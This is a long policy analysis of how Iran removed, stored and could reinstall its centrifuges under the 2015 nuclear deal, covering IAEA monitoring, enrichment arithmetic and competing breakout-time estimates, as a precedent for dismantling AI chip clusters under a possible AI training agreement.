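# Iran's dismantled centrifuges under the 2015 nuclear deal, their reinstallation, and what this implies for dismantling AI clusters

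## Centrifuges, enrichment and the 2015 nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran, six other countries and the European Union agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, better known as the Iran nuclear deal. Iran accepted limits on its ability to enrich uranium, and the others lifted sanctions in return. To meet one of those limits, Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It stored them, with their pipework and electronics, in an unused hall at its Natanz site, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran rebuilt its enrichment capacity and then exceeded the earlier level, using both machines from that hall and new ones.

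People who study possible agreements to limit AI training look at this case because it is a documented example of equipment being dismantled but not destroyed. Such an agreement might have governments take apart large clusters of AI chips and store them, and Iran's record is some evidence of how long that would delay their reuse.

### What enrichment does

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the slightly lighter isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment means raising that share. Most power reactors run on uranium with 2 to 5% uranium-235. Bombs typically use about 90%, which is what "weapon-grade" means here. The IAEA classifies enriched uranium as low-enriched below 20% uranium-235 and high-enriched at 20% or above.

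The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a centrifuge plant separates them by mass. It uses uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when warmed or when the pressure is lowered. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in mass between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium, and that difference is under 1%. UF6 corrodes many metals and reacts with moist air to form a solid residue and toxic hydrogen fluoride, so the whole plant has to be clean, dry and sealed.

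A gas centrifuge spins a thin-walled upright cylinder, called the rotor, inside a casing pumped free of air. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of export-controlled parts, *Appendix B to Part 110*, gives a rotor diameter of 75 to 650 millimetres and a wall speed of 300 metres a second or more. At that speed the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. A slow circulation along the rotor's length then carries the lighter and heavier fractions to opposite ends, where fixed tubes scoop them out.

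A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. In an example from *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 2019), a training manual for IAEA inspectors, one pass takes natural uranium from 0.71% to 0.87% and leaves a depleted stream at 0.58%. Operators therefore connect centrifuges with pipes to form a cascade. Each stage sends its enriched gas to the next stage and its depleted gas back to the previous one, and in Whitaker's example eleven stages bring the product to 2.87%. A centrifuge also processes only about a fiftieth of a gram of uranium a second, so every stage needs many machines working in parallel. The stage where fresh gas enters has the most machines, and the number per stage falls towards both ends of the cascade.

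A real plant divides its capacity among many small cascades running in parallel, so that the operator can shut one for repairs without stopping the rest, or set different cascades to different enrichments. Iran's cascades usually have 164 to 174 centrifuges. All the centrifuges in a cascade are physically identical, and Whitaker points out that nobody can tell by looking at one how enriched the gas inside it is. This is largely why a plant for reactor fuel worries other governments.

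Enrichment work is usually measured in separative work units (SWU), the amount of separation needed to turn a given quantity of feed into given quantities of richer product and poorer waste. A centrifuge's capacity is the number of SWU it delivers in a year. Whitaker puts relatively small centrifuges at 5 to 30 SWU a year. Iran's first-generation machine, the IR-1, delivered about 0.79, according to *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2015). The later Iranian models relevant here, the IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6, are each several times as productive.

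### What a cascade needs besides centrifuges

Centrifuges need other equipment to enrich uranium. At the feed station, operators heat solid UF6 in steel cylinders until it turns to gas, reduce its pressure and pipe it to the cascades. Smaller pipes, called headers, link the machines within each stage and connect one stage to the next. Valves let the operator isolate a machine or a whole cascade, and pressure transducers (electronic gauges) show whether the gas is flowing properly. At the far end, withdrawal stations chill the enriched and depleted streams until they freeze, then move the material into cylinders.

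Vacuum pumps, used with chemical traps, keep air out of the casings, since even thin gas would drag on a rotor moving at such speed. A centrifuge motor turns in step with the frequency of its current, so it needs a frequency inverter to convert ordinary mains electricity to a much higher frequency that the operator can vary. Control matters most during start-up, when a long rotor passes through critical speeds at which it vibrates violently. The vibration can destroy the rotor if the bearings do not damp it.

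The negotiators knew this, and *Annex I* to the deal, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published, lists pipework, valves, pressure transducers, frequency inverters and withdrawal equipment alongside the centrifuges Iran was to remove.

Once everything is in place, though, a centrifuge plant starts quickly. According to Whitaker, a cascade takes about an hour to reach steady operation, compared with 10 to 40 days for gaseous diffusion, the older method that centrifuges replaced. But new cascades first need passivation, a period in which UF6 circulates and reacts with the fresh metal surfaces while the operator withdraws no product.

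### Why most of the work comes early

Enriching uranium to 3.5% takes well over half the work needed to reach 90%.

Most of the uranium-238 that must be removed to enrich uranium to 90% is already gone at 3.5%, when the uranium is useful only as reactor fuel. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 3.5%, an ideal plant has to remove about 800 atoms of uranium-238, leaving seven atoms of uranium-235 in 200. To reach 90%, it has to remove only about 192 more, leaving seven in just under eight.

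Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, which changes the proportions but not the pattern. By Whitaker's rules of thumb, a kilogram of 3% uranium takes about 4 SWU and a kilogram of 90% uranium about 200. Making that kilogram of 90% uranium requires roughly 33 kilograms at 3%, which take around 125 SWU to produce, or some 60% of the total. Lincy and Milhollin's figures give a larger share, three quarters, because they put one bomb's worth at about 4,000 SWU from natural uranium but only 955 SWU from a stock at 3.5%. The estimates differ mainly because Lincy and Milhollin assume that an operator in a hurry would throw away material still containing 1% uranium-235, which saves work but uses up more of the stock.

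A country with a stockpile of low-enriched uranium has already done part of the centrifuge work needed for a bomb. If a deal limited only centrifuges, a country with a large stockpile would be much closer to a bomb than one would expect from its number of centrifuges. The 2015 deal capped both centrifuges and the stockpile.

### Significant quantities and breakout time

To estimate how close a country is to a bomb, analysts need a figure for how much material a bomb takes. Most use the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For high-enriched uranium, this is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, converts that to about 28 kilograms of uranium metal enriched to 90%, or about 40 kilograms of UF6.

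The number is a convention for planning inspections and includes an allowance for manufacturing losses. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the common understanding that it is enough for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. A capable designer could use less. Lincy and Milhollin assume 16 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in the finished core, the amount in a design Iraq pursued in the 1980s, and cite experts who think seven kilograms could be enough for a lower-yield weapon.

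Breakout time is the time a country would need, from the moment it decides to, to produce one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium. The count ends while the enriched uranium is still a gas. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, notes that the country would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the other components and fit the result to a missile. The association expects this to take several months or longer. For one part of that work, converting pure high-enriched compounds into finished metal parts, the IAEA's planning figure is one to three weeks, assuming that the workshops already exist and their staff have practised. Breakout time is therefore a fairly narrow measure, covering only enrichment capacity. Negotiators liked it because inspectors can see enrichment at a declared plant better than any other step.

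### Iran's programme before the deal

Three Iranian enrichment plants matter here. The main plant at Natanz, largely underground, was built for production, and a pilot plant at the same site was used mostly for research. Fordow was a smaller plant under a mountain. The table shows the three plants in October 2015, just before Iran began removing centrifuges. Its figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2015), except for the estimate that about 700 machines were enriching at Fordow, which comes from the Belfer guide.

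| Plant | Model | Installed | Enriching uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz main plant | IR-1 | 15,420 (90 cascades) | 9,156 (54 cascades) |
| Natanz main plant | IR-2m | 1,008 (6 cascades) | none |
| Fordow | IR-1 | 2,710 (16 cascades) | about 700 (4 cascades) |

That makes a little over 19,000 centrifuges, only about half of which were enriching uranium. The pilot plant had several hundred more, including full test cascades of the IR-2m and IR-4. All the centrifuges at the main plant were in one production hall, Hall A, which Iran had designed for about 25,000. The second hall, Hall B, had no centrifuges.

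Iran had built this up over about eight years. Lincy and Milhollin's table of IAEA counts shows no centrifuges enriching at the main plant in February 2007, about 3,900 two years later and 9,156 by August 2012. The advanced IR-2m centrifuges came later, increasing from 180 in February 2013 to 1,008 by that August, though Iran never fed them with uranium. Iran stopped installing centrifuges in the autumn of 2013, during talks on an interim agreement. Under that agreement, which took effect in January 2014, Iran also stopped enriching uranium above 5%, having previously enriched some to nearly 20%.

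In November 2015 Iran also had a stock of about 8,300 kilograms of UF6 enriched to around 3.5%. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that this was enough for roughly seven bombs if Iran enriched it further. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the framework that negotiators reached in April 2015, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. According to the Belfer guide, that estimate assumes Iran would use its stock and every installed machine at Natanz and Fordow, including the idle ones.

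### The bargain and its dates

The text in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015) lists the parties as Iran on one side and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on the other, together with the EU's foreign policy chief. Iran wanted relief from sanctions. The others wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, and the Obama administration aimed to keep it at one year or more for at least ten years.

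Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to keep no more than 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed and no other types. For the first ten years, only 5,060 of them, at Natanz, would enrich uranium. This cut the number of installed machines by about two thirds, but the number operating by only about half. For fifteen years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and do no enrichment at Fordow. The United States and the EU would suspend their nuclear-related sanctions once the IAEA had verified that Iran had taken the main steps it agreed to, and could reimpose them if Iran violated the deal.

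Negotiators concluded the deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015, and the UN Security Council endorsed it six days later. On 18 October, "Adoption Day", the commitments took effect and Iran started removing centrifuges. Sanctions relief followed on 16 January 2016, "Implementation Day", after inspectors confirmed the work.

In May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the deal and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in stages. FDD's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019) records that by November 2019 Iran had passed the caps on its uranium stock and enrichment level and was enriching at Fordow again. A year later the IAEA (2020) found it feeding uranium into a cascade of 174 IR-2m centrifuges at the main Natanz plant. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) set its provisions to expire ten years after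 Adoption Day. Iran declared the deal over on that date, 18 October 2025, four months after a war with Israel.

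## What Iran took apart and how it was stored

Iran had to cut the number of centrifuges installed at the main Natanz plant and Fordow from 19,138 to 6,104, which meant removing 13,034. It also had to remove most of the several hundred at the pilot plant. Annex I of the deal, as published by the EEAS, lists what Iran had to remove from each plant, where the equipment had to go and how inspectors would monitor it. At one wing of Fordow, Iran had to remove even the blocks that the centrifuges stood on, while at Natanz it could leave the cables and control cabinets in place.

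### The main plant at Natanz

Under paragraph 27, Iran could keep 5,060 IR-1s at the main plant, in no more than 30 cascades. They had to stay in units that were already operating, connected as they were. Under paragraph 29, Iran had to move all the other centrifuges in Hall A (10,360 IR-1s and all 1,008 IR-2ms) to Hall B.

The same paragraph required Iran to remove the equipment that joins centrifuges into a cascade: the UF6 pipework, including the sub-headers (the branch pipes within a cascade), valves, pressure transducers and frequency inverters. Iran also had to dismantle one withdrawal station that was already out of service, with its vacuum pumps and chemical traps. To restart a stored cascade, Iran would have to reinstall the pipes and inverters as well as the centrifuges.

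But the Natanz list is shorter than the one for Fordow. It doesn't include electrical cabling, control cabinets, mounting blocks or feed stations, and the only vacuum pumps on it are those of the one withdrawal station. Iran also would not need a new building to put the old machines back. According to the IAEA's November 2015 report, Hall A was designed for 144 cascades, and Iran had filled 96 positions and finished the preparatory installation work for the other 48. With 30 cascades left, 114 positions had no centrifuges.

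### The pilot plant

The pilot plant at Natanz had six lines, two for production and four for research. Two of the research lines held full test cascades, one of IR-2ms and one of IR-4s, with about 160 machines each. Paragraphs 33 and 34 gave Iran until 30 November 2015 or Implementation Day, whichever came later, to finish testing these cascades. It then had to move the machines to Hall B.

The two production lines each held a cascade of IR-1s. Under paragraph 41, Iran had to move the centrifuges from cascade 6 to Hall B, together with their pipework, valves and inverters, and leave the space empty until its research programme needed it. The centrifuges in cascade 1 stayed where they were, but Iran had to make them unusable. It removed the rotors and injected epoxy resin, a glue that sets hard, into the sub-headers and the pipes for feed, product and waste. It also took out the controls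 and the electrical systems for vacuum, power and cooling.

Iran continued centrifuge research on a smaller scale. It could still test single centrifuges and small cascades, including a cascade of up to ten IR-4s, and keep developing the IR-6 and the newer IR-8. Welded pipes mixed the enriched and depleted gas from the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades back together, so the tests produced data but no stock of enriched uranium.

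### Fordow

At Fordow, Iran could keep 1,044 IR-1s in six cascades in one wing, but could have no uranium anywhere in the plant for fifteen years. In four of the cascades, Iran only had to remove the pipes that let one cascade further enrich what another had produced. Two of these four stood idle, and the other two kept spinning empty while Iran and Russia prepared to use part of the plant to make stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive and used in medicine and industry.

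The last two cascades, which had never contained uranium, were for that isotope project. Iran disconnected them from the main UF6 feed pipe and moved most of their UF6 pipework into monitored storage at Fordow rather than Natanz. The four nearly intact cascades were probably the four that had enriched uranium before the deal, since those were in this wing and no other cascade at Fordow had ever received UF6. If so, the Fordow equipment that Iran had used was also the easiest to restart.

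Iran had to clear the rest of Fordow in two steps. First it removed the centrifuges, pipework, valves, gauges and inverters from two more cascades in the same wing and from the whole of the other wing, along with the other wing's feed and withdrawal stations. Then it removed the electrical cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps, as well as the mounting blocks in the emptied wing. All of this was to go to Hall B. EEAS's *Annex V*, which gives the order of the deal's steps, made only the first step a condition for sanctions relief. Iran had a further year to complete the second.

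### Running, idle, stored or disabled

The deal therefore left Iran's centrifuges in several conditions. The numbers in this table follow from the IAEA's 2015 counts and the limits in Annex I. The numbers for the pilot plant are approximate.

| Condition | Where | What Iran removed | Centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available for enrichment | Main plant, 30 cascades | Nothing | 5,060 |
| In place, either idle or spinning without uranium | Fordow, 4 cascades | Pipes for tandem operation | About 700 |
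| In place, cut off from the uranium feed | Fordow, 2 cascades | Most UF6 pipework | About 350 |
| Removed to storage in Hall B | All three plants | The centrifuges, their pipework and their inverters | About 13,500 |
| In place, made inoperable | Pilot plant, cascade 1 | Rotors, controls and electrical systems, with epoxy injected into the pipes | About 160 |

To restart the four nearly intact Fordow cascades, Iran needed to do little more than bring back uranium and start the motors. A stored cascade needed much more work. Technicians had to mount every centrifuge, reconnect the pipes and inverters, and make the whole system airtight again, though they could do all of this with the original parts. Iran damaged equipment so that reassembly alone would not be enough only in cascade 1, which held about 1% of the centrifuges it took out of service.

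The negotiators did require Iran to physically disable the reactor it was building at Arak, which could have produced plutonium. Iran had to remove the calandria, the vessel at the reactor's core, and fill its openings with concrete. For centrifuges, the negotiators relied almost entirely on storage and inspection, a choice that critics of the deal disputed.

### How inspectors watched the store

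Under paragraph 70, the IAEA could monitor the stored centrifuges and infrastructure continuously for fifteen years, to check that they stayed in Hall B unless Iran needed them to replace failed machines. Two diplomats told Bloomberg that inspectors were present at every stage of the removal and wrote down each machine's serial number, according to *Expert*, an account of the Bloomberg report in the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune. That list, together with seals and surveillance on the store, gave the agency what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the equipment was.

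Some of the seals were electronic and reported their status to inspectors at the site. *Inspections and Monitoring*, another chapter of the Belfer guide, points out that they could not send this information to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. The system therefore depended on having people in Iran. Iran agreed to let inspectors into the relevant Natanz buildings daily on request, to give them long-term visas and working space, and to raise the number of approved inspectors to between 130 and 150. The IAEA estimated in February 2016 that monitoring the whole deal and using the broader inspection rights Iran had accepted would cost €9.2 million a year.

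Iran could take centrifuges out of Hall B only to replace IR-1s that failed at the main plant, and only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. It could not make new IR-1s until its stock of spares fell to 500. Because it had more than 10,000 in storage, this amounted to a production ban.

Iran used this right regularly. The IAEA reported that Iran withdrew 48 IR-1s in the reporting period that ended in November 2016, and its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2017) gives 124 for the next one. *Analysis of the IAEA's Eighth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* (Albright and Stricker, 2017) gives 57 and 16 for two later periods. Albright and Stricker had expected only 40 to 50 failures a year at the rate Iran was producing enriched uranium. They suggested that the machines were breaking down more often than before the deal, or that Iran was running them harder than its output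 implied, by enriching depleted uranium back to the natural level. They also complained that the IAEA's reports had become too sparse for outsiders to judge whether Iran was complying. The withdrawal figures were one of the few clues to how the plant was running.

The replacement rule also meant that the stored IR-1s had to work, which gave Iran a legitimate reason to keep them in good condition. Iran had far more of them than it needed as spares. It withdrew 245 over those four periods, which covered about a year. At that rate, the surplus from the main plant alone would have lasted around forty years.

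### Counting rotors and bellows

Watching Hall B could not reveal whether Iran was assembling new centrifuges elsewhere, so paragraphs 79 and 80 called for the IAEA to track rotor tubes and bellows for twenty years. Bellows are flexible sections that join rotor tubes end to end in some longer machines. Both components are hard to make, and no centrifuge works without a rotor, so knowing where all the rotors are gives a good idea of how many centrifuges a country can build.

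Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those inside existing centrifuges, and inspectors counted and numbered them. Iran also declared the equipment it used to make them: flow-forming machines (which shape metal tubes), filament-winding machines (which make tubes from carbon fibre), and the mandrels around which the tubes take shape. The IAEA monitored all of these. Iran continued to make rotor tubes after the deal took effect, under monitoring and for the work that the deal permitted, and by early 2017 it was using carbon fibre that the agency had sampled and tested.

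The weak point was that Iran supplied the starting inventory. Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini, in *Implementation Day Report*, objected that the IAEA had counted what Iran declared but could not determine whether the declaration was complete. *Inspections and Monitoring* concedes much the same. Iran's missile programme used the same kinds of machines and materials as centrifuge production, such as high-strength steel and carbon fibre, and Iran did not have to declare those used for missiles. The IAEA could therefore be much more confident that a centrifuge in Hall B was still there than that Iran had no others hidden elsewhere. Even its confidence about declared equipment depended on Iran's cooperation, which Iran sharply reduced from 2021.

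### How fast the machines came out

Iran started removing centrifuges on 18 October 2015. By 15 November it had taken out 4,112 IR-1s and 160 IR-2ms at its main plant, Natanz, and 258 IR-1s at Fordow, where they were still lying in the cascade hall. According to an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, that appears in The Iran Primer's *UN* (2015), Iran was removing about 147 IR-1s a day at Natanz, faster than expected, but only about six IR-2ms. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* gives a rate of nine a day for Fordow.

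Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer and former IAEA director who had supervised centrifuge disassembly elsewhere, was not surprised. He told Bloomberg that once the work becomes routine, "it's not much more difficult than changing a set of tires".

At 147 a day, Iran would have needed about 70 days to remove all 10,360 surplus IR-1s, finishing in the last week of December. The IAEA confirmed the work on 16 January, 90 days after it began. Iran may well have finished removing the centrifuges earlier, because the IAEA's announcement also depended on Iran completing other tasks, such as getting rid of most of its enriched uranium and disabling the core of the Arak reactor.

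The early rate may overstate how quickly Iran could remove used centrifuges. None of the centrifuges it removed in the first four weeks had been enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. Used machines contain UF6 and its residues, so technicians have to empty them first and handle them more carefully. About 4,100 of the surplus IR-1s had been in use until that October, and Iran left these until later. Between mid-November and mid-January it removed the remaining 6,248 surplus IR-1s, at least 100 a day, so the used machines slowed the work little, if at all.

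The institute thought the IR-2m figure might be low because Iran was handling its better machines more carefully, or because it had started on them later. The later figures suggest that a late start was at least part of the reason. Iran still had 848 IR-2ms to remove in mid-November, which would have taken until April at six a day. It finished by 16 January, so it must have averaged at least 14 a day.

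Politics also affected the pace. The Iran Times thought President Rouhani's government was hurrying to get sanctions lifted before the parliamentary elections on 26 February. In November a group of hard-line members of parliament complained to Rouhani that the dismantling was too fast. Another member, Alireza Zakani, who headed the parliament's commission on the deal, then announced that work at Fordow had stopped. RFE/RL's *Iran Stops Dismantling Centrifuges After Hard-Line Criticism* reported this but did not say whether Natanz was affected. Any interruption must have been fairly short, because Iran completed the first step at Fordow by mid-January.

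These rates show how quickly a motivated government can remove centrifuges. They are at best a loose guide to how quickly it can reinstall them, because removing a centrifuge doesn't require aligning it, testing its joints for leaks or preparing its inner surfaces for UF6.

### The two confirmations

*Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the IAEA report that triggered Implementation Day, confirmed item by item that no more than 5,060 IR-1s remained at the main plant, that all the surplus centrifuges and pipework from that plant were in Hall B under continuous monitoring, and that cascade 1 of the pilot plant was inoperable. At Fordow, Iran had removed all the centrifuges from one wing and left six cascades in the other. According to a footnote, the main plant was not enriching uranium on Implementation Day. Iran had stopped feeding gas into it on 28 October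 for the annual stocktaking, and resumed enrichment on 23 January.

On 15 January 2017, a year after the first confirmation and one day before the deadline, inspectors verified that Iran had removed the cabling, control cabinets, pumps and mounting blocks from Fordow and stored them at Natanz, along with the plant's surplus centrifuges. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, announced that Iran had done this on time (IAEA, 2017).

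### What Iran kept

Almost every centrifuge that Iran removed was still whole, and all of them stayed in the country. Iran stored them in Hall B, along with the pipes, valves and inverters they needed. Most of them had come from the neighbouring hall of the same plant.

Iran also kept the people who knew how to use the centrifuges. Annex I limited which centrifuges Iran's engineers could test and banned work on weapon design, but it did not require Iran to move the engineers out of the enrichment programme. Operators still ran 5,060 IR-1s and regularly installed replacements from storage, so they stayed in practice at the work that reinstallation would require. Researchers continued to test the advanced models at the pilot plant, and universities could study new designs by computer simulation.

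The annex also let Iran make up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year from the end of the eighth year, at first without rotors. After the tenth year, Iran could make them complete with rotors and start preparing Hall B, the storage hall, for IR-8s.

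## How much delay the stored centrifuges were expected to buy

The Obama administration said that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. Because Iran kept almost all of its surplus centrifuges, the one-year estimate depended partly on how long Iran would need to reinstall them. Analysts argued about this in 2015 and 2016, before Iran had tried. The most pessimistic thought Iran could have every centrifuge from the main plant running again in 45 days. At the rate Iran had first installed them, reinstalling them would have taken about two years.

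The administration kept its method classified. Albright (2015), in *Evaluating Key Components of a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, told the Senate that officials seemed to use much the same method as his own institute, and that their results tended to agree when both assumed the same centrifuges and uranium stock. The basic calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### The separative-work calculation

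Call the masses of feed, product and waste (known as tails) F, P and T, and the fraction of uranium-235 in each f, p and t. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium of either isotope, so:

F = P + T

fF = pP + tT

Together these give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F/P = (p − t)/(f − t)

To get from masses to work, physicists use a value function, which scores a kilogram of uranium by how well separated its isotopes are:

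V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture and rises as either isotope comes to dominate. The separative work is the value of the product and the tails minus the value of the feed:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

Matthew Sharp, a former government official, built a simple breakout model on these equations in *Coming Up Short* (Strategic Simplicity, May 2026), which accompanies his Foreign Affairs article with Nate Swanson, *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026). In the model, Iran enriches natural uranium to 3.67%, the deal's limit, and then to 90% in a single further step. A bomb takes 25 kilograms of the 90% uranium.

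Enriching uranium from 3.67% to 90% leaves tails at 1.5%. Each kilogram of product therefore needs (0.90 − 0.015)/(0.0367 − 0.015), or 40.8, kilograms of feed and leaves 39.8 kilograms of tails. V is 1.76 for the product, 4.06 for the tails and 3.03 for the feed, so the work per kilogram of product is 1.76 + 161.5 − 123.5, or about 40 SWU. For 25 kilograms of 90% uranium, Iran needs roughly 1,000 kilograms of 3.67% uranium and 1,000 SWU.

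Making the 1,000 kilograms of feed from natural uranium takes about 4,700 SWU, nearly five times as much as the final step. This follows from Sharp's figure of 4.7 SWU per kilogram of 3.67% uranium, which is correct for tails of 0.3%. Sharp gives the tails for this step as "0.003%", which must be a slip for a fraction of 0.003, because tails of 0.003% would require more than 20 SWU per kilogram.

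The 5,700 SWU total is a little high. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, put a bomb's worth of enrichment at about 5,000 SWU in a March 2015 Washington Institute analysis. Enriching directly from 3.67% to 90% is simple to model but wastes feed. Stopping at 20% on the way would save material but take longer.

### Month by month under the 2015 limits

In Sharp's scenario, Iran starts with the 300 kilograms of 3.67% enriched uranium and the 5,000 SWU a year of enrichment capacity that the deal allowed (5,060 IR-1s at about one SWU a year each). Each month it installs two more cascades of 170 IR-1s each, which start enriching the following month. The table shows the stock of 3.67% uranium with and without those extra cascades.

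| Month | Capacity with two cascades added a month (SWU a year) | Stock at month's end (kg) | Stock if Iran reinstalls nothing (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 389 | 389 |
| 2 | 5,340 | 483 | 477 |
| 3 | 5,680 | 584 | 566 |
| 4 | 6,020 | 691 | 655 |
| 5 | 6,360 | 804 | 743 |
| 6 | 6,700 | 922 | 832 |
| 7 | 7,040 | 1,047 | 921 |
| 8 | | | 1,009 |

With the extra cascades, Iran would have its 1,000 kilograms in the seventh month. The last 1,000 SWU would take a bit under two more months, for a total of about nine. Sharp then adds some time for reconfiguring the plant's cascades, which Iran had set up to make reactor fuel, and gets "closer to a year". Sharp admits that this added time is partly guesswork.

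If Iran reinstalls nothing, it needs about eight months to make the feed and another 2.4 months to enrich it into enough uranium for a bomb. Reinstalling IR-1s at this pace saves only one or two months. By the time it had enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would have reinstalled about 2,700 IR-1s, less than a quarter of the machines it removed from the main plant, and most would have run for only a few months. Reinstalling everything would take almost three years at that pace.

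Two of Sharp's round numbers understate the enrichment work required. A full significant quantity is about 28 kilograms of 90% uranium, and the deal's cap was 300 kilograms of UF6, which contains only about 200 kilograms of uranium. With both corrected, the model gives a breakout time of 13 months without reinstallation and 10 months with it, excluding any time for reconfiguration. Albright estimated an average of 12 to 14 months and a minimum of 11 to 12 for about 6,000 IR-1s without reinstallation. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) reports that US intelligence still estimated about a year in January 2019, when Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave a similar assessment.

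So a year was a reasonable estimate for the permitted plant and stock, but it depended on both limits. In Sharp's model, if Iran had cut its centrifuges to 5,060 but kept all its low-enriched uranium, it would have had only the final 1,000 SWU of enrichment left to do, which would have taken 2.4 months. If it had cut the uranium to 300 kilograms but kept all 19,000 or so centrifuges running, it would have needed about 2.3 months. Lincy and Milhollin assume a weaker IR-1 and a smaller bomb but find much the same pattern. In their estimate, 5,060 centrifuges need a year starting from natural uranium and 2.9 months starting from an ample stock of low-enriched uranium.

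Each extra 100 kilograms of low-enriched uranium would have saved Iran more than a month. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2021), Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary during the negotiations, credited the one-year figure to the removal of 98% of Iran's enriched uranium as well as the cuts to its centrifuges and the limits on developing new ones.

### Kuperman's three months

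In June 2015 Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in the New York Times that Iran's real breakout time under the deal would be about three months. He called it laughable to assume that Iran would race for a bomb with 5,060 centrifuges and leave some 14,000 others in storage. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, posted on 6 July, he set out his arithmetic. He accepted that the administration's assumptions led to a year, and then changed three of them:

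| Kuperman's change | Breakout time before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb needs 13 kg of weapon-grade uranium, not 27 kg | 12 months | 6 months |
| Iran recovers a sixth of its near-20% uranium from solid form | 6 months | 4 months |
| Iran reinstalls stored centrifuges, beginning with 1,000 IR-2ms in the first two months | 4 months | 3 months |

Of the nine months he took off, only one came from the stored centrifuges. More than half came from the size of the bomb.

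Halving the time is fair, and perhaps even cautious, if one accepts the figure of 13 kilograms. In Sharp's model, the permitted 300 kilograms would then supply more than half the feed, and the time without reinstallation would fall from about ten months to four. Kuperman took the figure from a Natural Resources Defense Council study, which gives that amount for a bomb-maker with "low technical capability" who wants a yield like that of the Hiroshima bomb. Graham Allison and Gary Samore, who had criticised his op-ed in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw* on 2 July, replied that most experts expected a first bomb to need more than an experienced designer would use. Richard Nephew, who had worked on the US fact sheet for the 2013 interim agreement, made a similar argument in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. He thought a government that had risked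 military strikes to get one bomb would want to be sure it worked.

The April framework did not mention Iran's near-20% uranium, which was a real gap. Iran had about 228 kilograms, mostly as oxide powder, scrap and reactor fuel. Kuperman took his estimate of its effect on breakout time from an earlier paper by Albright's institute, but Albright gave the Senate a smaller estimate. He said the average breakout time would be 10 to 11 months if Iran recovered about 15% of this stock within six months. The final deal, reached eight days after Kuperman's post, required Iran to turn its remaining near-20% oxide into reactor fuel, dilute it or send it abroad. Albright thought Iran might still recover some of the uranium from the fuel mixture, but the deal removed most of the basis for the four-month figure.

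Heinonen and Simon Henderson raised a different problem in the Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, which was that IR-1s might enrich faster than US officials assumed. The officials reportedly credited each IR-1 with 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, but Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had said in 2014 that IR-1s yielded less than 2 in practice. Heinonen and Henderson took him to be counting kilograms of UF6, which would mean up to 1.3 SWU in the usual units. At that rate, the breakout time would fall to seven or eight months even if Iran reinstalled none of its stored centrifuges. Sharp's model gives the same result at 1.3 SWU.

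That number is probably too high. Salehi gave it as an upper limit, and IAEA data cited by Heinonen and Henderson show that IR-1s only occasionally reached 1 SWU or slightly more. The United States could also test its assumptions on its own cascade of IR-1s, according to a New York Times report cited by the Arms Control Association. Nephew thought Iran's eight-year record was a good guide because Iran wanted a large stock of uranium to bargain with, and so had every reason to run its centrifuges as well as it could.

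### How quickly the machines could go back

Nephew agreed with Kuperman that Iran would not leave its spare centrifuges in storage during a breakout. But he argued that installing, balancing and spinning up thousands of them would take a long time, and that the administration's one-year estimate already allowed for this. Hurried or sloppy work was risky because "centrifuges tend to break in epic fashion".

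He could also point to how quickly Iran had installed centrifuges in the past. It installed slightly more than 5,000 between November 2011 and November 2012, and another 6,000 in the following year. It sometimes installed thousands in a few months and at other times only hundreds. Over those two years of rapid expansion, it installed fewer than the roughly 13,000 centrifuges it was about to put in storage.

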